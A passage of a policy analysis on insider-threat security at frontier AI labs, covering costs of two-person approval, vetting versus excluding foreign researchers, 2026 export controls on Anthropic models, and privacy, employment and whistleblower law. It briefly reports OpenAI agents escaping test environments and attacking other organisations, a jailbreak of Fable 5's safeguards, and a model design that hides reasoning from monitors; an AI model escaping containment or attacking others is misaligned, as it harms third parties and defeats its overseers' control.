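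This estimated slowdown is several times that from requiring approval for 2 per cent of launches. The estimate may be too high, since some discoveries would not help the other teams, and a lab can share a finished tool without explaining how it works. But it leaves out other benefits of open access, such as spotting a colleague's errors. A lab worried about speed should probably examine its limits on sharing information between teams before its approval rules.

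### Estimates for the highest security levels

No known study has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow an AI lab. The published estimates are qualitative expert judgements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the two lowest levels of protection for insights impose a minimal burden, and that a lab could probably reach the third while still looking like an ordinary company. They expect the top two levels to "reshape how organizations operate". They also expect security to reduce productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights means restricting conversations and documents as well as one set of files.

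Thiergart's "prohibitive productivity costs" is also a judgement, and she described the numbers in her talk as informal. She talks to many labs, so she probably knows what their managers fear, but those managers have not worked under SL5 either.

Under RAND's SL5, no one may interact with the protected system alone. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of their time on that system, and the second person gets nothing else done while present. Work that used to take 100 staff hours would then take 125, so the same staff would produce 20 per cent less. If they spent half their time on it, they would produce a third less. The true loss could be smaller, because two people working together catch mistakes, and a lab could move routine work to a less sensitive system. It could also be larger, because this rough calculation leaves out travel restrictions, isolated networks and the people who would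 quit.

A lab could replace these guesses with a measurement by introducing approvals one team at a time and comparing each researcher's change in pace with that of colleagues whose teams had not yet switched. A study by He and colleagues used this design to examine the adoption of AI tools. The lab would need a better measure of pace than the number of experiments, because researchers could easily keep that number up by running more small ones.

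### Velocity against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. He added that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, even from America's greatest adversaries. He was describing what leaders will do under pressure, without saying that they are right. If a lab alone accepts a 5 per cent slowdown, it may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't, while any theft it prevents is invisible.

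Some evidence from OpenAI supports him. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some left talks with leaders believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives set the warnings aside to meet release deadlines, and OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and acts promptly on reported problems.

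In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If the transfer lasts three months, it will take up about 6 per cent of a year's production engineering. A company that can divert this much work can spare some speed, so DePue's "can't" is too strong. But OpenAI made the transfer after its agents had broken into another company in July, and building the same defences earlier might have disrupted its work less. The work also covers much more than insider risk, so not all of the lost engineering time can be attributed to background checks or two-person control.

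People who favour stronger controls reply that speed is worth little if someone can steal the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. On this view, a lab can end up further ahead by working more slowly and keeping its secrets.

### How much delay a lower risk of theft is worth

A simple calculation puts both arguments in the same unit, months of lead. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A control reduces the chance of theft in a given year by 10 percentage points, for example from 15 to 5 per cent. On average, it saves a tenth of four months, or 0.4 months a year. A lab that works 3.3 per cent more slowly also falls 0.4 months behind in a year, so the control is worth having if it slows research by less than that. The general formula is:

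break-even slowdown = (cut in the yearly chance of theft × lead in months) / 12

In the earlier example, approvals for 2 per cent of launches took up 2.25 per cent of working time. If lost hours slow research in proportion, the protection outweighs the delay, and the lab could extend approvals to just under 3 per cent of launches before that stopped being true.

The result depends heavily on the 10-point reduction in risk, and nobody knows whether two-person control would achieve it. In the earlier example of 50 people with access to critical operations, the yearly chance that at least one turns against the lab was 4.9 per cent, so no control on insiders could cut the risk by 10 points. Two-person control would cut it by about 2.5 points if approvers skip half of the requests, and by about 4.4 points if they skip one in ten.

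| Lead | Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Lead saved per year | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 points | 0.4 months | 3.3% |
| 4 months | 4.4 points | 0.18 months | 1.5% |
| 4 months | 2.5 points | 0.1 months | 0.8% |
| 12 months | 10 points | 1.2 months | 10% |

The lab in the example could justify requiring approval for about 52 of its 4,000 weekly launches if approvers were careful, but only about 29 if they were careless. The number falls because a hurried approval delays work nearly as long as a careful one and gives less protection. Two-person control may also stop outside hackers who take over an employee's account, which would add to its benefit.

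Counting only months of lead leaves out the harm that thieves could do with a stolen model. They could use it for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons, which would matter even if the lab had no lead to lose. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the lab, so a lab that weighs only its own position will choose less security than the public would want. This is an argument for legal requirements or government help.

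The formula also leaves out sabotage. It could account for the month a lab might lose if an insider quietly ruined a training run, but not for a backdoor in a model that millions of people use, because delay is not the main harm. Counting these dangers strengthens the case for two-person control, especially for changes to training data.

Other omissions make the controls look better than they are. A theft may not erase a lab's whole lead, since the lab may have a better model by the time the stolen one is running. Approvals also do little to stop insiders from taking insights they have memorised. If a lab uses its own models to speed up its research, a slowdown compounds, because each delay postpones the tools that would make the next step faster.

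The calculation also assumes that only one lab slows down. If a law required the same controls of every American lab, none would fall behind the others as a result, and DePue's point about competition would mostly apply to rivals abroad. Those rivals would gain from the slowdown, but if they had been relying on theft, they would lose their easiest way of catching up.

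## Foreign researchers: vetting or exclusion

A lab worried about foreign spies can vet its foreign researchers individually or bar them all from its most sensitive work. This choice largely determines how much research time the lab loses to screening. Suppose 60 of a lab's 200 researchers are foreign persons under US export law, meaning they are not citizens, permanent residents, or protected refugees or asylees. If vetting takes a week of each person's time, the lab loses 60 of its 10,400 person-weeks a year, or 0.6 per cent. If the lab bars all 60 from frontier work, it loses up to 30 per cent of its research effort until it finds replacements. Under a national ban, every other American lab would be looking for replacements at the same time.

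### How many researchers come from abroad

The figure of 60 is invented, because frontier labs don't publish the real one. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not American citizens and that some were Chinese citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026).

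*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, cites two broader counts of AI talent, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the think tank MacroPolo. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives a figure for the labs themselves.

| Source | Date of the figure | What it measures | Share |
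|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | July 2023 | Leading AI researchers in the US who were born or educated abroad | About 70% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | Top-tier AI researchers at US institutions whose first degree was from China | 38% |
| MacroPolo, as cited by Just Security | 2024 | Authors at leading AI conferences whose first degree was from China | 38%, up from 29% five years earlier |
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | 2026 | Technical staff at leading US labs who were born abroad | Up to 70% |
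| Mulligan, OpenAI | April 2026 | The world's 300 leading AI researchers who are not American | About half |

The 2024 figure warrants some caution because MacroPolo's 2022 count gave the same percentage for a different group. None of the figures measures the share of foreign persons. A Beijing-born researcher who became an American citizen counts as foreign-born, and an American with a degree from Toronto counts as foreign-educated, but neither is a foreign person. Ding and Alfozan were not foreign persons either, because they were permanent residents.

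Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most of the labs' engineers from their own best models. That may be too strong, since some of the 70 per cent must have citizenship or a green card, which gives permanent residence. Chinese and Indian citizens often wait many years for a green card because the law limits how many employment-based green cards each country's citizens can receive. A rule based on legal status would therefore affect them most.

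### The deemed-export rule

Legal status matters because of the deemed-export rule. When someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the Export Administration Regulations treat it as an export to that person's country. Letting a colleague read a document or look at a screen can count as a release. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a Chinese colleague a controlled chip design, she needs a licence whenever sending the design to China would require one. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

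Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. AI labs have a newer problem, because a model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The answers may be controlled even if the model is not, so the tester's nationality matters. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a record of opened files would miss information generated in this way.

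Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will be passed on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Separate arms export regulations are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese citizens.

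### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The Commerce Department first used export controls against particular AI models in June 2026. During early discussions of that month's executive order on AI, someone proposed banning foreign nationals from working on the most capable models, but the proposal never reached a draft (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). A week and a half after the president issued the order, the department imposed something close to this ban on one company.

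On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive covering two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model with added safeguards for general use. The directive required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

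Officials were responding to a report from Amazon researchers about a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and not to any reported suspicion about Anthropic's staff. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find too.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its foreign staff lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. Employees with green cards were legally exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee may also receive a deemed export by using an internal tool or AI agent that calls a controlled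 model. At a company where AI agents write much of the code, this could affect a large part of an employee's ordinary work.

On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. So for four more days, foreign staff at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while the licence requirement for Fable 5 still stood.

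The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. None of these terms concerns staff vetting.

No public account measures how much the order disrupted research. The closest is NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which draws on the New York Times. Managers' explanations changed several times, and nearly a week later many employees still didn't know why the government had acted. Their messages were mostly about customers and the company's future rather than delayed experiments. Staff could still use Anthropic's other models.

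As a rough estimate, if 30 per cent of a lab's researchers were foreign persons and each lost a fifth of their output for 18 days, the lab would lose about 0.3 per cent of a year's research. If the ban were permanent, the lab would lose 6 per cent every year.

### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion argue that vetting cannot protect a lab from a government that threatens the families of the lab's employees. In January 2026 eleven US senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the department's 17 national laboratories. Most of their reasoning would also apply to an AI company.

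New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports the senators' argument that background checks cannot rule out the risk, because Chinese law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work and the Chinese government intimidates people abroad. The senators also doubt that the Department of Energy can properly vet so many people. About 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting permanent residents, received permission to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, and the senators say that China increasingly hides people's ties to the Communist Party.

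The argument about coercion is the hardest to answer. A loyal researcher could pass every check and hear a month later that the police have visited her parents. Nothing in her history would have predicted the visit, and she might be too frightened to report it. The argument about numbers is weaker for an AI lab, because it needs to look closely only at the few people who could do the most harm.

Alfozan's arrest in October increased support for exclusion. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued again that the industry should focus on hiring American citizens, Infobae reports. In November Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, called foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat, according to Mint. She pointed out that a spy can learn useful things, such as a lab's plans and partners, without stealing a model.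 This makes limits on access to weights less reassuring, but an American spy could learn the same things.

Citizenship is also a poor measure of exposure to coercion. The threat works because the Chinese police can reach a researcher's relatives, and they still can after the researcher becomes an American citizen. A ban on Chinese citizens would exclude a person with no close family left in China and admit a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai.

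Even if Chinese citizens were much more likely to become harmful insiders, a ban would mostly exclude harmless people. In the earlier example of a lab with 5,000 staff and 5 harmful insiders, suppose that 500 of the staff are Chinese citizens and that each is five times as likely as any other employee to be one of the 5. On average, the ban would remove 1.8 of the 5 insiders and about 498 people who would never have harmed the lab. The fivefold rate is an assumption, and no public data on AI labs could confirm it.

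Exclusion would also slow research considerably. For a lab with a four-month lead, a ban that slows research by 6 per cent would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 18 percentage points to offset the lost time. That is far more than the 4.9 per cent yearly risk from all insiders combined in the earlier example of 50 people with access to critical operations. Counting harm to the public would justify a larger slowdown, as it would for two-person control. But exclusion also creates a risk, because researchers who lose their jobs take the lab's algorithmic insights with them. Some would probably go to China, which recruits such people through state programmes.

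### What the China Initiative did

The best evidence on how scientists react to a crackdown comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned failure to disclose Chinese ties on grant forms and similar paperwork rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after filing them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, although many cases were still open. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

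In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a study of the effect on scientists, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go, so the researchers also traced departures through the institutions that scientists listed on their papers.

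Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary of this work by Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The initiative cannot explain the whole increase, because departures had been growing since at least 2010, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. The survey makes it likely that fear accounts for some of the increase, but doesn't show how much.

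The effect could be weaker at AI labs than at universities, because lab researchers don't depend on federal grants, which many of the charges involved, and few employers elsewhere can match the labs' pay. It could also be stronger, because these researchers can find a new job within weeks and know more that a rival would want. A ban would be harsher than the China Initiative, which never barred Chinese scientists from working in their field, so there is little reason to expect fewer people to leave.

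### The case for graded vetting

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to judge foreign staff by their contacts and conduct, and to match the depth of each review to the person's access. They base their approach on the technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

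They would divide foreign staff into three groups:

- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, with criteria adapted from the government's guidelines for security clearances.

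The review of contacts comes from the arms export regulations. For certain transfers, the regulations let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern instead of rejecting them by nationality. Reviewers look for regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that someone might pass technology on.

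The lab would lose much less research time with this approach than with exclusion. Suppose 10 of the 60 foreign researchers in the example need export licences and each waits six months. If their output falls by a fifth while they do other work, the lab loses one person-year out of 200, or 0.5 per cent. A week's inquiry for each of the 60 brings the total to about 1.1 per cent in the first year.

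Graded vetting still excludes some people from some work. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep Chinese citizens out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, because of the policy of refusing arms-export licences for them. They would let Chinese citizens use the models for other purposes.

The contacts test could also become a nationality test in effect. Almost every Chinese citizen has "continuing contact" with other Chinese citizens, including their parents. If reviewers count every phone call home as a warning sign, they will reject nearly all Chinese applicants, and more slowly than a ban would. The test works only if reviewers ask what the contact involves, such as whether a relative works for the security services or whether somebody has started asking about the lab.

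### Two researchers, tested against both policies

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese citizen on a work visa trains models at an American lab. Her parents live in Chengdu, and she calls them every week and visits once a year. A ban on foreign researchers would end her work at the lab. Someone who threatened her parents could then no longer use her access to the lab, but could still pressure her to reveal what she remembers.

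Under graded vetting, a reviewer would ask a foreign researcher about her relatives' jobs, her finances and whether any government official had approached her. The lab could let her design training runs while requiring a second person to approve changes to the data, as it should for everyone. It would not let her export weights. These limits would reduce what a foreign intelligence service could force her to do, even if the reviewer learned nothing useful.

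The lab also needs her to speak up if someone threatens her family, which she is unlikely to do if she expects to lose her job and her visa. The lab could promise in advance to move her to less sensitive work on full pay while it brings in the FBI. Thomas Cavanagh, an aircraft engineer who turned to espionage because he feared that a reinvestigation would expose his debts, shows what can happen when an employee expects only punishment. Even with such a promise, she might decide that silence is safer for her parents, a risk that no vetting method can remove.

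The other researcher is an American citizen with no family abroad. A foreign intelligence officer, posing as a consultant, has begun paying him for "market research". A ban on foreigners would not affect him, and the deemed-export rule would not limit what his colleagues may show him. Graded vetting would also miss him if the lab applied it only to foreign persons, as a plan written for export control normally does. If the lab gave everyone with the same access the same review, it might notice the outside income, but the chance may not be high, since most of the spies in Herbig's data were Americans who had passed a check of this kind.

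| Researcher | Ban on foreign persons | Contacts review for foreign persons only | Contacts review for everyone with sensitive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a visa, parents in China | Excluded | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| The same researcher with a green card | Admitted | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| Naturalised American, parents in China | Admitted | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| American in the pay of a foreign service | Admitted | Not reviewed | Reviewed, and possibly caught |

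A green card would move the Chinese researcher from the top row to the one below it, but it would not change her parents' situation. The fast track to citizenship that Mulligan proposed in April would have a similar effect. It would help labs keep their staff and free them from the deemed-export rule, but it would do little to prevent coercion.

The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at an Nvidia customer, a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, acknowledged in November that he had had an affair with her. The two are not related. NPR had not independently verified the claims about her when it published *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid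 Nvidia fallout* (2026), and no public evidence shows that he gave her secrets. If the officials are right, a hiring rule based on citizenship would not have prevented this contact, because he is an American citizen.

### Policy at the end of 2026

By the start of December 2026, the US government had neither announced a general ban on foreign staff at AI labs nor published a rule on when their access to a model requires a licence. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI security, offers willing companies help with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel think this help would make confidential vetting easier, and want the government to publish a clear framework for it, built on technology control plans.

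The June letters left the law unclear. The Commerce Department sent them privately and published nothing about them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Mayer Brown's lawyers called it novel to treat access to a model as an export, because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department could send another lab a similar letter without warning, so a lab with many foreign staff would be wise to know in advance who could keep working on which model.

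On 16 November, the department announced a rule against remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using chips they are barred from buying, and did not address the staff of American labs. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and the Nvidia affair increased support in both parties for stricter controls on chip sales in the year-end defence bill. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the new majority's plans for AI were still unclear.

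## Privacy, employment law and dissent

A lab that investigates its staff has to follow employment and privacy law. Legislators wrote most of this law to protect applicants for ordinary jobs from careless or prejudiced employers. Its security exceptions apply mostly to the government and government contractors.

### What a lab may ask

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background checks by outside firms. A lab that hires such a firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Someone whose rights the lab violates can sue for at least $10,000. A lab doesn't need permission when it already suspects misconduct, so the act mainly affects hiring and routine rechecks.

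Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. According to Just Security, he said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His objection is stronger against giving candidates a copy of the report than against notifying them of the check. A spy already expects a check and learns little from the notice, but the report could show him which of his contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed. However, an honest applicant may need the report to correct a mistake, such as being confused with a company director in Shanghai who has the same name.

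In the same article, Khawam and Schnabel suggest two solutions. The government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override state disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either could take away the applicant's chance to correct the file, so she would need another way to contest it.

California's Fair Chance Act bars most employers from asking about criminal convictions before they make a conditional job offer. An employer who then wants to withdraw the offer because of a conviction must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. The applicant gets at least five business days to reply. The law reduces a lab's security only slightly, because the lab can still learn of a recent fraud conviction before a new engineer has access to anything. California also restricts employers'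 use of credit reports, but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should include most of the people a lab would want to check.

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. A company investigating a specific theft may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the missing property and the company reasonably suspects them. The employee may refuse, and the company cannot dismiss anyone on the result alone. The act lets the federal government test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors, so the government could polygraph a lab's employees in cases where the lab itself lawfully could not.

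Federal law also limits screening by origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act bans discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. The citizenship rule protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents, but not researchers on work visas. Visa holders may still have a claim under Section 1981, an older civil rights law that federal courts in California have applied to non-citizens. A lab that rejected only Chinese citizens would also risk a claim of national-origin discrimination.

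Both bans have security exceptions, but a lab cannot invoke them on its own judgement. An employer may reserve a job for citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Under Title VII, it may also turn away someone who does not meet a national security requirement imposed by statute or executive order. Companies can break the law by being too cautious about export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export-compliance checks.

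European law is stricter about criminal records. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer may process data about convictions only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An applicant's consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that someone who wants a job can freely refuse. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, so it applies to Google DeepMind in London. The EU's code of practice calls for background checks, but a voluntary code probably doesn't count as legal authorisation, so the records a lab may check still depend on the country.

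### The rocket scientists' case

The leading American case on vetting scientists is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011). NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs the staff. In 2007, 28 employees sued over a new background check. All held jobs the government classed as non-sensitive, and many had worked there for decades without any government check. Under a 2004 presidential order, they had to complete the check by October 2007 or lose access to the site and face dismissal.

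The employees objected to questions on two forms. The first asked about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counselling for it. The second, sent to their referees and former landlords, asked for any reason to doubt the employee's honesty and for adverse information about finances, mental stability, "general behavior or conduct" or "other matters". An appeals court held that the treatment question and the open-ended questions probably violated a constitutional right to informational privacy, meaning an interest in keeping personal matters from the government.

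The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Alito, writing for six justices, assumed "without deciding" that such a right exists, and held that these questions would not violate it. His main reasons were that the government has much more latitude as an employer than it has with citizens at large, and that the Privacy Act limits what it may disclose from its files. The questions had to be reasonable, but the government didn't have to prove that they were necessary or that no less intrusive method would work. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but would have ruled that the right does not exist.

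The Court therefore did not decide whether the right exists or how far it extends. It also did not rule on how an employer may use the answers. The staff had found a list of "suitability" factors on the laboratory's internal website. The list included health problems, as well as adultery, which it described as a possible security issue if it exposed someone to blackmail. The government's lawyer said that NASA did not use the list, and the Court did not consider it.

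The ruling doesn't settle what a private lab may do, because this part of the Constitution restrains governments, not companies. The Privacy Act, which reassured the justices, doesn't cover a company's own files. State law can be stricter. California's constitution explicitly protects privacy, and the state's supreme court held in 1994 that people can enforce this right against private organisations. In such cases, judges weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the reasons for it. A lab's continuous vetting would be more intrusive than the check at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but the lab might also have stronger reasons.

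*Nelson* would matter more if federal agencies vetted lab staff under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI security. The Privacy Act would then protect the agencies' files, but it would not normally bind a lab that received information from those files.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

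On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Three OpenAI safety researchers had argued for preserving the ability to do this. OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher and former chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Its security officers found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. The company dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

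OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described. It denies that their safety concerns played any part in the firings and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published its evidence. At least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

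The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what they were told differ:

- Korbak says the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
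- Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

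Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Because the messages disappeared, investigators can't check them for a leak, and the researchers can't use them to prove there was none. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the dismissals.

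California law bars employers from demanding access to an employee's personal accounts and messages, except for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Employers may use that material only for the investigation or related proceedings. No known court ruling addresses whether OpenAI's request met this test.

Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets. OpenAI has countersued and accuses Apple of relying on unauthorised monitoring of a former employee's personal messages after he left, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple calls the counterclaims a distraction, and the trial will begin in July 2027.

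### Why a leaker can look like a whistleblower

Insider programmes look for employees who are unhappy with the company, read documents outside their own work, keep copies, talk often to outsiders and hide those conversations. An employee gathering evidence of a danger may do all of these things. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which has 5 harmful insiders, also has 50 employees worried enough to consult outside experts. If both groups are equally likely to use disappearing messages, investigators who look for such messages will find ten worried employees for every harmful insider, along with many people who just like privacy.

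Investigators can tell critics from leakers only by learning what each person passed on and to whom. That usually means reading their messages, which is intrusive and also shows the company who its critics are. An employee can be both a sincere critic and a leaker. Someone who fears that a new model design will hide the model's reasoning may be unable to explain the danger without describing the design, which would be valuable to a rival.

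OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the memo calling it China's leading AI lab, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An employee who raises a warning can also be dismissed for unrelated reasons, which makes retaliation hard to prove or disprove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

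The three researchers OpenAI fired said in a letter to its safety oversight groups that they feared the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear would also weaken security, because frightened staff are less likely to report a colleague's suspicious behavior.

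### Whom the law protects

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a superior. The law did little for people worried about AI, since many of the risks they feared involved no violation of the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage.

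The California Legislature partly closed the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

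| Who reports what, and to whom | Protected in California? |
|---|---|
| Any employee reports a violation of the law to the government or a superior | Yes |
| An employee responsible for safety incidents reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior | Yes, even if no law was broken |
| Another employee reports the same risk, with no violation of the law | Probably not |
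| A contractor reports either | Generally not |
| Anyone gives confidential information to a journalist or an outside researcher | Generally not |

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her punishment. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

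SB 53 also helps enforce promises about security. Large labs must follow their published safety frameworks, so any employee may report a lab that promises two-person approval for exports of weights but lets one engineer export them alone. But the law has large gaps, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It doesn't clearly define who is responsible for safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages.

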